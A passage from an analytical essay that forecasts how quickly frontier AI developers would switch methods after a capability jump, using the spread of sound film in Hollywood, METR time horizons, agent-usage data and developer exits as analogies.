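Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated the argument about self-improvement. AI development already relied heavily on AI when they wrote, and they expected automation to keep increasing gradually, with no single moment when everything changed. The AI Futures Project accepts that the increase will be continuous, but points out that a continuous curve can be steep, like the face of Mount Everest. A takeoff could therefore produce a capability jump without breaking the trend, provided it made existing methods uncompetitive before developers could adapt.

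The two sides also draw opposite lessons from driving. The AI Futures Project notes that teenagers learn to drive within a few months, so driving does not inherently require decades of practice. It expects AI to become better at learning from few examples. A commenter on its post who had taught people to ride motorcycles replied that learners seem to use abilities they already have, some of which may come from evolution. If so, AI could need much more training than a teenager even if it learned efficiently.

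Another reader objected to treating popular chatbots as proof of rapid diffusion. The reader argued that the time organisations take to put AI agents in control of real processes matters more for AI safety, and that some organisations still require people to sign papers by hand and fax them, decades after adopting email. This is a good reply to the figures for doctors and lawyers, which include people who only ask a chatbot for a second opinion. It is less persuasive about frontier developers, who already let AI write much of their code.

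The best recent evidence for the slow side is the rejected research papers, since finding a new production regime is an open-ended task. Adopting a regime that a competitor has already shown to work is less open-ended. The developer knows that a solution exists and can measure how close its own model has come, so more of the work has answers that are easy to check. AI help may therefore speed up the changeover after a jump more than the discovery that causes the jump.

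The two groups disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. In Kapoor et al. (2025), *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, members of both groups support independent auditing and openness from developers, and oppose letting AI improve itself without outside monitoring. Second Thoughts reduces Narayanan and Kapoor's position to a prediction that no quick route leads to AI general enough to break the pattern of earlier technologies, and a choice to keep people in charge of AI systems even when removing them would be faster. The short waits that Anthropic has adopted suggest how hard competition makes that choice.

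### Which differences change the estimate

The starting estimate for how fast AI development could be reordered is three years, the time from *The Jazz Singer* to all-sound production. The differences below would change that estimate for frontier developers after a capability jump.

These push the estimate up, towards a slower change:

- The company that found the new method could keep it secret, whereas ERPI supplied every studio on the same terms.
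- A method that needed more chips or different ones could require years of construction.
- A law could impose waiting periods, and those Amodei recommends might add up to a year or more over several generations of models.

These push it down, towards a faster change:

- AI can do part of the work of changing over, and its share is growing. This is probably the most important difference.
- Developers would recognise a jump sooner than the studios did, and would have less income from old products to protect.
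- Existing data centres could run many new methods without rebuilding.
- Customers could use the new models at once, so developers would not have to keep producing for those without equipment.

The direction of these is unclear:

- Open weights could help followers to catch up, or could let them postpone learning the new method by building on someone else's model.
- A frightening jump could lead governments to halt development, or could convince them that they had to win the race.
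- Slow adoption by businesses would leave developers with less money to pay for a changeover, but would also give those that fell behind more time to catch up.

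## Measuring how fast AI developers have changed their methods

AI developers have adopted new methods several times since 2012. For each change, three dates show how quickly they copy each other: when the method first succeeded publicly, when the first rival matched it, and when all the leading developers had it. The first date corresponds to the opening of *The Jazz Singer*. As with sound film, years of research came before each success, and the intervals between these dates don't include them.

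### Image recognition and the transformer

In October 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto won ImageNet, an annual photo-labelling contest, with a neural network. Its five best guesses left out the right label for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Most entrants in 2013 used similar networks, and nearly all did in 2014. The change took about two years and cost little. The Toronto team had trained its network in less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games, and many competitors were university groups with no expensive equipment to replace.

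Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in June 2017. It compares all the words in a passage at once, whereas earlier networks processed them one at a time. OpenAI used it for its first GPT model a year later, and by mid-2019 Facebook and Microsoft were also training transformers. Google still used the older design in part of its translation service in June 2020. The transformer's first gains in translation were modest, so it looked more like a steady improvement than a capability jump.

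### Reasoning models

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Developers teach it to do this in post-training, using problems whose answers a program can check. This training is a form of reinforcement learning, which developers had previously used mainly to make models helpful and polite.

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first prominent reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The company hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its lead, but this gained it little time. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks later, and Google followed in December. In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of its finished model, R1, and described how it had trained it. xAI and Anthropic released reasoning models in February, less than six months after o1.

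Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 without a reasoning version, and its first reasoning model was Muse Spark in April 2026, 19 months after o1. The leading developers therefore took 19 months if Meta counts as one of them, and five if it doesn't.

Ten weeks is very little time to invent, test and train such a model, so DeepSeek and Google had probably begun before they saw o1. The short intervals show how long rivals took to finish and release their models. A method that nobody else had been working on could take longer to copy.

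Developers also moved quickly because they could build on models they already had. OpenAI built o1, o3 and o4-mini on GPT-4o, according to the technology news site The Decoder. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3. The two models predicted text about equally well, but o3 scored 149 on an index of capability while GPT-4o scored 127, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Studios had similarly added recorded music to finished silent films in 1928, although that improved the films far less.

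*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. If so, the company kept its position for more than two years while its pretraining hardly improved.

It is less clear that reasoning models were a jump in capability. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (August 2025) judged that progress on software tasks had been perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, without any very large jumps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress had accelerated on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. A developer without a reasoning model was at a serious disadvantage in those fields, but it still needed pretraining, and its data centres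 kept their value.

### AI agents in the developers' own work

An AI agent is a model that can edit files, run programs and respond to the results over many steps. Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and OpenAI followed with Codex in April. Willison (2026) places the turning point near the end of 2025, when GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 became just good enough to handle many harder programming problems.

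Most of the change inside OpenAI came in 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, says the median researcher made modest use of agents at the start of the year. By mid-August, the median researcher's use had passed $600 a day at the prices customers pay, and by October it had reached $2,400. Until June, OpenAI's researchers together worked more hours than their agents ran. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. These figures measure activity, and some of the later rise in spending came from a shift to more expensive models.

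OpenAI published a second report, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, on 18 November. It estimates how often agents finished researchers' tasks without human help, grouping the tasks by how long they would take a person. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results.

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% | 46% |
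| Four to eight hours of human work | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied widely by type of task. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% when writing the code that runs finished models for customers. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise since March could partly reflect better choices of task as well as improvements in the agents.

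People still made most of the important decisions, and high-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes interviews in which researchers complained about the agents' judgement. The researchers credited humans with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

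Anthropic measures the share of its research and development that Claude leads. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, although Claude itself supplied some of the ratings used to calculate it.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times. The estimate covers only clearly defined tasks. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, but outsiders cannot check that explanation properly. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

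Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculated how much faster researchers would have to work to double the overall pace. In Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, capability grows through more computing power and through better methods. Suppose each supplied half of the earlier growth. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows for two to three times. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments, which her simple model treats as equally important:

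R = √(L × C)

Here R is the rate at which researchers find improvements, L is research labour and C is the computing power for experiments. If C stays the same, doubling R takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten because researchers find the easiest improvements first. Anthropic staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

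The range of four to nine depends heavily on treating labour and computing power as equally important. If labour counted for two-thirds of the result, the range would fall to about three to five. The staff estimates are also weak evidence, since people can easily misjudge how much time a tool saves them. But on any of these figures, the daily work of research has changed much more than how fast the models improve.

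### The length of tasks that models can do

METR also measures how capable models are by their 50% time horizon, which its researchers introduced in March 2025. A model's horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The researchers timed people on a set of mostly software tasks and tried the same tasks with AI models. They then fitted a logistic curve to each model's results, like the one for wired theatres but with the logarithm of task length in place of the date, and took the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

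From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it has recently doubled about every 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. The horizon would grow tenfold in a year at the new rate, compared with 3.3-fold at the old one.

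The rate of growth is more reliable than the horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Few long tasks have measured human times. In an earlier version of the test, METR (2026) timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that lasted eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

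The same proportional increase in task length is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

Research is also messier than the tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons at the stricter standard of 80% success with data on work inside the companies. The horizons extrapolated from METR's scale were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data implied and 41 times as long as Google's implied. METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff did not consider any of the resulting evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows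 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

Time horizons help explain why agents became useful to developers when they did, but they don't provide a date comparable to the opening of *The Jazz Singer*. The horizon rose steadily, and developers gave agents more work as it rose.

### What pretraining loss adds

Pretraining loss measures the first stage of production separately. A developer shows a model text it has not seen and records the probability it gives to each next piece, called a token. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

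L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(next token)

Here N is the number of tokens. A lower loss L means better predictions. Perplexity is e raised to the power L, and can be thought of as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on code that it had written and kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity fell by 2% a year in the first period and 14% a year in the second.

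AI assistance could explain some of this, but a simpler explanation could be a backlog of research. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. This fits The Decoder's report that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described GPT-5.5 as the result of a two-year research effort. If so, the steep line shows how fast a developer can apply research it has already done, and it may soon flatten.

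Other measures of capability showed no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises a hypothesis METR published on 5 December, that this happened because models differ in how well they use many tokens of output. Loss measures only how well a model predicts the next token, but a model can write thousands of tokens while working on a hard problem.

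Loss also doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which publishes Anthropic's loss curve. Someone who followed only OpenAI's loss from 2023 to 2025 would have seen very little change and missed the move to reasoning models.

### Which developers left, and why

Five well-known developers gave up trying to build leading general models in 2024 and early 2025. The last column is a judgement.

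| Developer | Date | What happened | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection AI | March 2024 | Microsoft hired most of its staff | High costs and few paying customers |
| Adept | June 2024 | Amazon hired its chief executive and much of its team | Cost of training models |
| Character.AI | August 2024 | Google hired its founders, and it turned to other companies' models | Cost of training models |
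| Aleph Alpha | September 2024 | Moved to software that helps organisations use AI | Much richer competitors |
| 01.AI | January 2025 | Stopped training its largest models | Cost, and cheaper models from rivals |

A new method probably does not explain why these five companies changed course. The first four did so before OpenAI released o1. 01.AI did so four months after the release, but its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, attributed the decision to the cost of training very large models. All five were using much the same methods as the leaders. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion in 2023, but even that was not enough without customers.

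In most of these cases, a richer company hired the staff without buying the business. Hollywood's weaker studios had theatres, stages and film libraries to sell, but a struggling AI developer's staff may be worth more to a buyer than its models, which soon go out of date.

After two larger mergers, by contrast, the developers kept training frontier models. Google combined its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023, and xAI became part of Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026.

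Some developers fell behind and recovered. Google's first answer to ChatGPT, the chatbot Bard, made a factual error in its launch advertisement in February 2023, but two years later Google's Gemini models were among the best available. Meta, after Llama 4, paid $14.3 billion for a stake in the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive to run a new laboratory. Both had profitable businesses that could pay for a recovery, as Loew's theatres did for MGM when it was slow to make talkies.

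New companies also caught up, including DeepSeek, xAI, Mistral and Moonshot AI, which all started in 2023. None of them exists because of reasoning models, but the reasoning model R1 made DeepSeek famous, much as sound had raised the standing of Warner Bros.

There is no clear case of a leading developer leaving the field because its methods had become obsolete. Less prominent developers may have given up without announcing it, some perhaps because they could not learn the new methods. But reinforcement learning and agents made existing models and data centres more useful, so this record is weak evidence about who would survive a change that made them worthless.

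### Comparing AI with sound film

The table gives the time from each first public success. For agents, the first two dates are product release dates, because developers did not announce when they began using agents internally.

| Change | First public success | First rival | All leading developers or studios | Old method abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | October 2012 | About 1 year | About 2 years | About 2 years |
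| Transformer | June 2017 | 1 year | About 2 years | More than 3 years |
| Reasoning models | September 2024 | 10 weeks | 5 months, or 19 including Meta | No, pretraining continues |
| Agents in developers' own work | February 2025 | 2 months | Not known | No, people still direct the work |
| Sound film | October 1927 | Fox was already making sound films | About 15 months | About 3 years |

AI developers have copied each other faster in recent years, and all but Meta adopted reasoning models in less than half the time the main studios needed to prepare for talking films. But AI developers have kept their old methods and built on them, which is easier than abandoning them as the studios abandoned silent production. The closest match for the full change in film is image recognition, where the old methods disappeared in two years, but that field had little equipment to replace.

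The figures for agents allow a rough comparison with the spread of sound. New American features took 1.8 years to go from 10% to 90% sound. If Claude's share of Anthropic's work rose from 1% to 26% in six months along a logistic curve, it would go from 10% to 90% in about seven months. OpenAI's success rates imply a slower rise, taking two to two and a half years. Each calculation uses two data points, and neither measure has passed 50%, so the later part of both curves is a guess. It makes sense that Claude's share of work would rise faster than OpenAI's success rates, because researchers can hand work to an agent before it is reliable if they are willing to correct its mistakes.

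Computing equipment has been easy to redirect. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. The computing power that the affected research used for Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, and about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. Film studios could not have moved crews from silent stages to sound stages so easily in 1928, because there were hardly any sound stages.

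Methods have therefore changed within months, while the leading firms have mostly stayed the same. Jobs at these firms have changed more in content than in number. At OpenAI, fewer researchers now ask colleagues for technical help, and one support team has stopped holding office hours. In a survey, the median researcher said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents. But OpenAI was still hiring in 2026, and contributions to its safety and alignment research rose by 77% between January and September, partly because of new staff.

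Workers who score and label AI answers have been more exposed. In September 2025, xAI dismissed about 500 general annotators and said it would hire many more specialists. The dismissed annotators were in a position closer to that of the theatre musicians, because the company needed less of their work.

At least 5,000 theatre musicians were out of work 18 months after the major studios signed their contracts for sound. OpenAI's agents began working more hours than its researchers only in the summer of 2026, so it is too soon to know whether researchers will lose their jobs too.

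## Making a forecast from the comparison

People in the film and equipment businesses knew more about sound than anyone else, yet many of their forecasts were badly wrong. Anyone forecasting a changeover in AI could easily repeat their mistakes.

### How insiders forecast sound

In February 1927, a Western Electric manager estimated that theatres would need about 200 amplifiers a year. ERPI was a month old and had equipped a dozen theatres, and five large producers had just agreed to wait before adopting sound. According to the figures in *Battle of the Giants*, ERPI equipped 145 theatres in 1927, 889 in 1928 and 2,111 in 1929. The manager had assumed that early demand would continue unchanged, so the estimate was reasonable for the first year but less than a tenth of the true figure by the third.

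Warner Bros. made the opposite mistake about the same market by planning too many installations. According to *Enticing the Audience*, the studio cut its plan for 1927 from 350 installations to 300 because Western Electric was running four months behind. The lower figure was still twice the number ERPI installed that year.

The Film Daily (1928) reported in August 1928 that Joseph Schenck of United Artists had said in London that talking pictures would last no more than four or five months. He had heard Vitaphone features and found them "artificial and too mechanical". He did see a future for recorded music, sound newsreels and short talking films, and he expected large theatres to keep their orchestras. *Lights of New York* had opened in July, but *The Singing Fool* did not open until September.

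His own company soon ignored the forecast. Within a week, The Film Daily reported that Samuel Goldwyn, who made films for United Artists, had announced two talking pictures. By mid-October the company had begun "a heavy production of dialogue pictures", according to *Most of United Artists' Players Will Speak in New Productions* (1928) in Exhibitors Herald and Moving Picture World. In early December, Variety (1928) reported that D. W. Griffith was recording dialogue on United Artists' new sound stages.

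Schenck had judged talking pictures by the first few examples. Edward Kellogg, an engineer at General Electric, later admitted to a similar misjudgement. *The Big Hedge* quotes him recalling that he and his colleagues had seen mainly demonstration films, and never a talking picture with a good story. Schenck may also have been trying to reassure customers, since United Artists had signed its sound licence three months earlier.

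Others expected the change to happen faster than it did. In April 1928 a writer for The Film Spectator (1928) watched one reel of *The Lion and the Mouse* and concluded there would be no market for silent films within a year. He was right about what audiences would prefer, but he overlooked how long it would take to equip theatres for sound. Small producers were still selling silent westerns in 1929.

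In September 1928, Harrison's Reports, a newsletter for exhibitors, objected with good reason that talking pictures were drawing crowds partly because so few theatres could show them. The Bronx had more than a million people but only two theatres with sound. However, the newsletter also wrongly predicted that only some theatres would specialise in talkies while the rest continued with silent films.

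Jesse Lasky of Paramount made the most accurate forecast. He told Motion Picture Classic (1928) that most of his studio's pictures would have sound effects and dialogue within a year. He had an advantage because he helped decide what Paramount made.

The worst financial forecast came in 1930, when the Standard Statistics Company put amusements at the top of its list of "depression-proof" industries. *Boom to Bust* reports the first-quarter figures behind this forecast, which show the six leading film and theatre companies up 85.4% on the year before and an index of 306 industrial companies down 18.5%. Another firm argued that people had kept going to the cinema through earlier slumps.

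By late May, 700 theatres in and around New York had closed. By December some theatres were charging 35 cents, and the industry lost money the following year. The analysts had mistaken a temporary gain from sound for protection against the slump. The earlier slumps had also been much milder.

### Forecasting with structured analogies

People often forecast by analogy, and *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) lists historical analogies among the practices that forecasting researchers commonly recommend. The danger is that a forecaster will think of one striking case and stop there. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested a more disciplined method:

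1. An administrator describes the situation to a group of experts.
2. Each expert lists as many similar cases as possible and rates how similar each one is.
3. The expert matches the outcome of each case to a possible outcome of the new situation.
4. The administrator works out a forecast from the lists.

"Structured Analogies for Forecasting" reports a test in which experts predicted what the parties to eight conflicts would decide. Unaided experts were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Forecasts from structured analogies were right 46% of the time. Accuracy was 60% among experts who could think of at least two similar cases and had direct experience of the closest one.

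A later paper, *Relative performance of methods for forecasting special events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2015), was less encouraging. It found that structured analogies improved accuracy by only 5.1% on average over unaided judgement. The Delphi method, in which experts revise their answers over several rounds after seeing a summary of the group's views, improved accuracy by 22.3%, and having groups talk until they agreed on a forecast improved it by 40.6%. Green and Armstrong, by contrast, had found that collaboration did not help.

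Neither study covered how long an industry would take to change its methods, so these figures are only a rough guide to how well the method would work here. Nobody now working has direct experience of Hollywood in 1928, although many AI researchers remember the arrival of the transformer. The method is useful for this comparison mainly because it makes the forecaster write down the slow cases as well as the fast ones.

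### Defining the event

A forecast needs a target that people can check afterwards. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) suggests that vague targets may be why most early AI forecasts did badly. It gives one exception. In 1995 a leading AI textbook extended the trend in chess programs' ratings and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world's best players in 1997.

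The forecast below uses these definitions, whose thresholds are arbitrary:

- **Start:** the day a developer releases a model made by a new method, provided that two independent evaluators later find that existing methods would need at least ten times the computing power to match it.
- **Companies:** the eight companies with the best models on a chosen public ranking that day.
- **Change of method:** every one of the eight that still trains frontier models uses the new method for its best model, and none is developing new models by the old method.
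- **Exit:** a company closes, stops training frontier models or comes under a competitor's lasting control.

The forecast applies only if a jump takes place. Sarma and colleagues recommend such conditional questions because they are more useful for making decisions.

Changes in method and company exits need separate forecasts, but they affect each other. A company that stops training models is no longer counted when measuring how many have changed method, which can make the change look faster. Theatre closures likewise raised the share of theatres with sound.

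### How long the change of method might take

All the estimates below are illustrative. The table lists seven past cases with a rating out of 5 for how closely each resembles a changeover among AI developers after a jump. The ratings are one person's judgement, and a panel of experts would probably disagree about them.

| Case | Years | Likeness | Main reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound film, United States | 3 | 4 | A few large companies abandoned the old method |
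| Image recognition | 2 | 3 | AI researchers, but little equipment to replace |
| Transformer | 4 | 3 | AI developers, but a gradual improvement |
| Sound film, Germany | 3 | 2 | Started late and could learn from Hollywood |
| Sound film, Japan | 10 | 2 | Silent films stayed profitable |
| Digital cameras | 11 | 1 | Established directors could wait |
| Colour film | 26 | 1 | Black-and-white films could still compete |

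The durations are only roughly comparable. Most run from an early success to the end of the old method, but digital cameras and colour had no clear starting point, so theirs cover just the rise from 10% to 90%. The table lists the transformer's "more than three years" as four.

Facilitators usually combine such cases in an average weighted by likeness, according to *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field. An ordinary weighted average gives 5.8 years here, but colour film alone supplies 1.6 of them. Averaging the logarithms of the durations reduces the effect of one extreme case:

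T = exp(Σ(w × ln t) / Σw)

Here t is the length of each case in years, w is its likeness rating, and T is the combined estimate, 4.2 years.

The next step is to adjust for the differences between film and AI. Each number below multiplies the estimate, so a number under 1 shortens it:

- AI does part of the work of changing over: 0.5. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast suggests this figure, although it measures something slightly different.
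- Developers recognise a jump quickly, and their customers need no new equipment: 0.8.
- The first company keeps its method secret: 1.2.
- The new method needs more chips or buildings, or a law imposes waiting periods: 1.25.

Together, the four adjustments multiply the estimate by 0.6, reducing it to 2.5 years. The seven past cases vary so much that a single figure would be misleading. If durations follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with the same spread as those cases, there is an 80% chance that the change would take between one year and a little over six, and a 59% chance that it would take three years or less. Uncertainty about the adjustments would widen the range.

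### Rerunning the forecast

Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the same spread. The row that starts from the studios' contracts uses Gomery's dates for the adoption of sound, 11 May 1928 to September 1930.

| Version | Middle estimate | Chance of three years or less |
|---|---|---|
| Main forecast | 2.5 years | 59% |
| American sound dated from *Don Juan* | 2.8 years | 55% |
| American sound dated from the contracts | 2.4 years | 63% |
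| American sound left out | 2.8 years | 53% |
| All three sound cases left out | 2.7 years | 57% |
| American sound as the only case | 1.8 years | 76% |
| All seven cases given equal weight | 3.4 years | 42% |
| AI gives no help | 5.1 years | 23% |
| AI makes the work four times as fast | 1.3 years | 89% |

The start date for American sound film makes little difference to the forecast once other cases are included. Leaving Hollywood out lowers the chance by only six percentage points, because image recognition and German sound film were about as quick. The relevance ratings matter more, since treating every case as equally relevant lowers the chance to below half.

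The forecast depends most on the assumption about how much AI will help, and film history provides no evidence on that, so a forecaster should revise the number as evidence comes in. Sarma and colleagues suggest setting triggers for such revisions in advance, for example when AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Early results after a jump could also justify a revision. If none of the other seven companies had released a model made by the new method within a year, the forecast would need to be longer, because the method would be spreading more slowly than reasoning models did, which most leading developers had within five months.

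### How many companies might leave

The exit rate for film is based on the nine established companies in the earlier table of studios. It excludes RKO, which did not exist in 1927, and Tiffany, which was much smaller. Within three years of *The Jazz Singer*, competitors had bought control of First National and of Loew's, the parent of MGM. Fox did not keep control of Loew's, so only First National counts as an exit, a rate of one in nine, or 11%. If the three years start from the contracts of May 1928 instead, Pathé's sale in January 1931 also counts, and the rate doubles to 22%. The start date therefore matters much more for exits than for method change.

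No leading AI developer has left the field, but five less successful ones gave up in 2024 and early 2025. If each of the eight companies has a 20% chance of leaving within three years, an average of 1.6 would leave. The 20% figure is illustrative. It allows for the debts behind today's data centres, which raise the risk, and for the rich parent companies that could rescue some developers.

The claim that a jump would sink "many" developers also needs a threshold, and three of the eight is reasonable. If the companies' fates were independent, the chance of at least three exits would be 20%, or 5% with the lower film rate of 11%. Without the film evidence, a forecaster might reasonably choose anything from 10% to 30% for each company's chance of exiting, which would put the chance of at least three exits between 4% and 45%.

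Companies are unlikely to exit independently of one another, because a collapse in lending could hurt several at once, as it did after 1929. Suppose there is a 20% chance of such a collapse, in which each company has a 60% chance of exiting, and that otherwise each has a 10% chance. The average is still 1.6 exits, and the chance of at least three is 22%, almost the same as before. But the chance of five or more rises from 1% to 12%.

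These figures include exits from any cause. Some developers would probably leave even without a jump, so three exits would not show that the new method had caused them. To test that, a forecaster would need to estimate in advance how many developers would leave anyway, and then look at the reason for each actual exit.

### Common errors and their direction

Most of the mistakes in forecasting from sound film push the answer in a predictable direction.

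| Error | Example | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the shortest dates | Starting from the contracts of May 1928 | Method change too fast |
| Relying on one famous case | Using only Hollywood | Method change too fast |
| Leaving out those that close | Ignoring theatres that shut without buying sound equipment | Spread too fast |
| Applying production figures to users | Expecting hospitals to change as quickly as AI developers | Use too fast |
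| Applying users' figures to production | Judging studios by small theatres | Method change too slow |
| Assuming early demand will continue | The estimate of 200 amplifiers a year | Spread too slow |
| Judging a technology by its first products | Schenck's four or five months | Method change too slow, or missed altogether |
| Blaming technology for debt | Treating Fox's collapse as a result of sound | Too many exits |
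| Mistaking a temporary gain for safety | "Depression-proof" films | Too few exits |

People who live among the earliest users can especially easily confuse production with use. A review reprinted by The Nation, apparently from June 1929, reported that silent films had virtually disappeared from the bigger theatres on Broadway. But at the end of that year, more than half of the country's theatres still had no sound.

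Using the wrong measure can also give nearly the right figure. Half of American theatres had sound 2.8 years after *The Jazz Singer*, so using the theatre figure in place of the studios' three years would cause little error. The same substitution could cause a large error for AI, where developers may change their methods years before most of their customers do.
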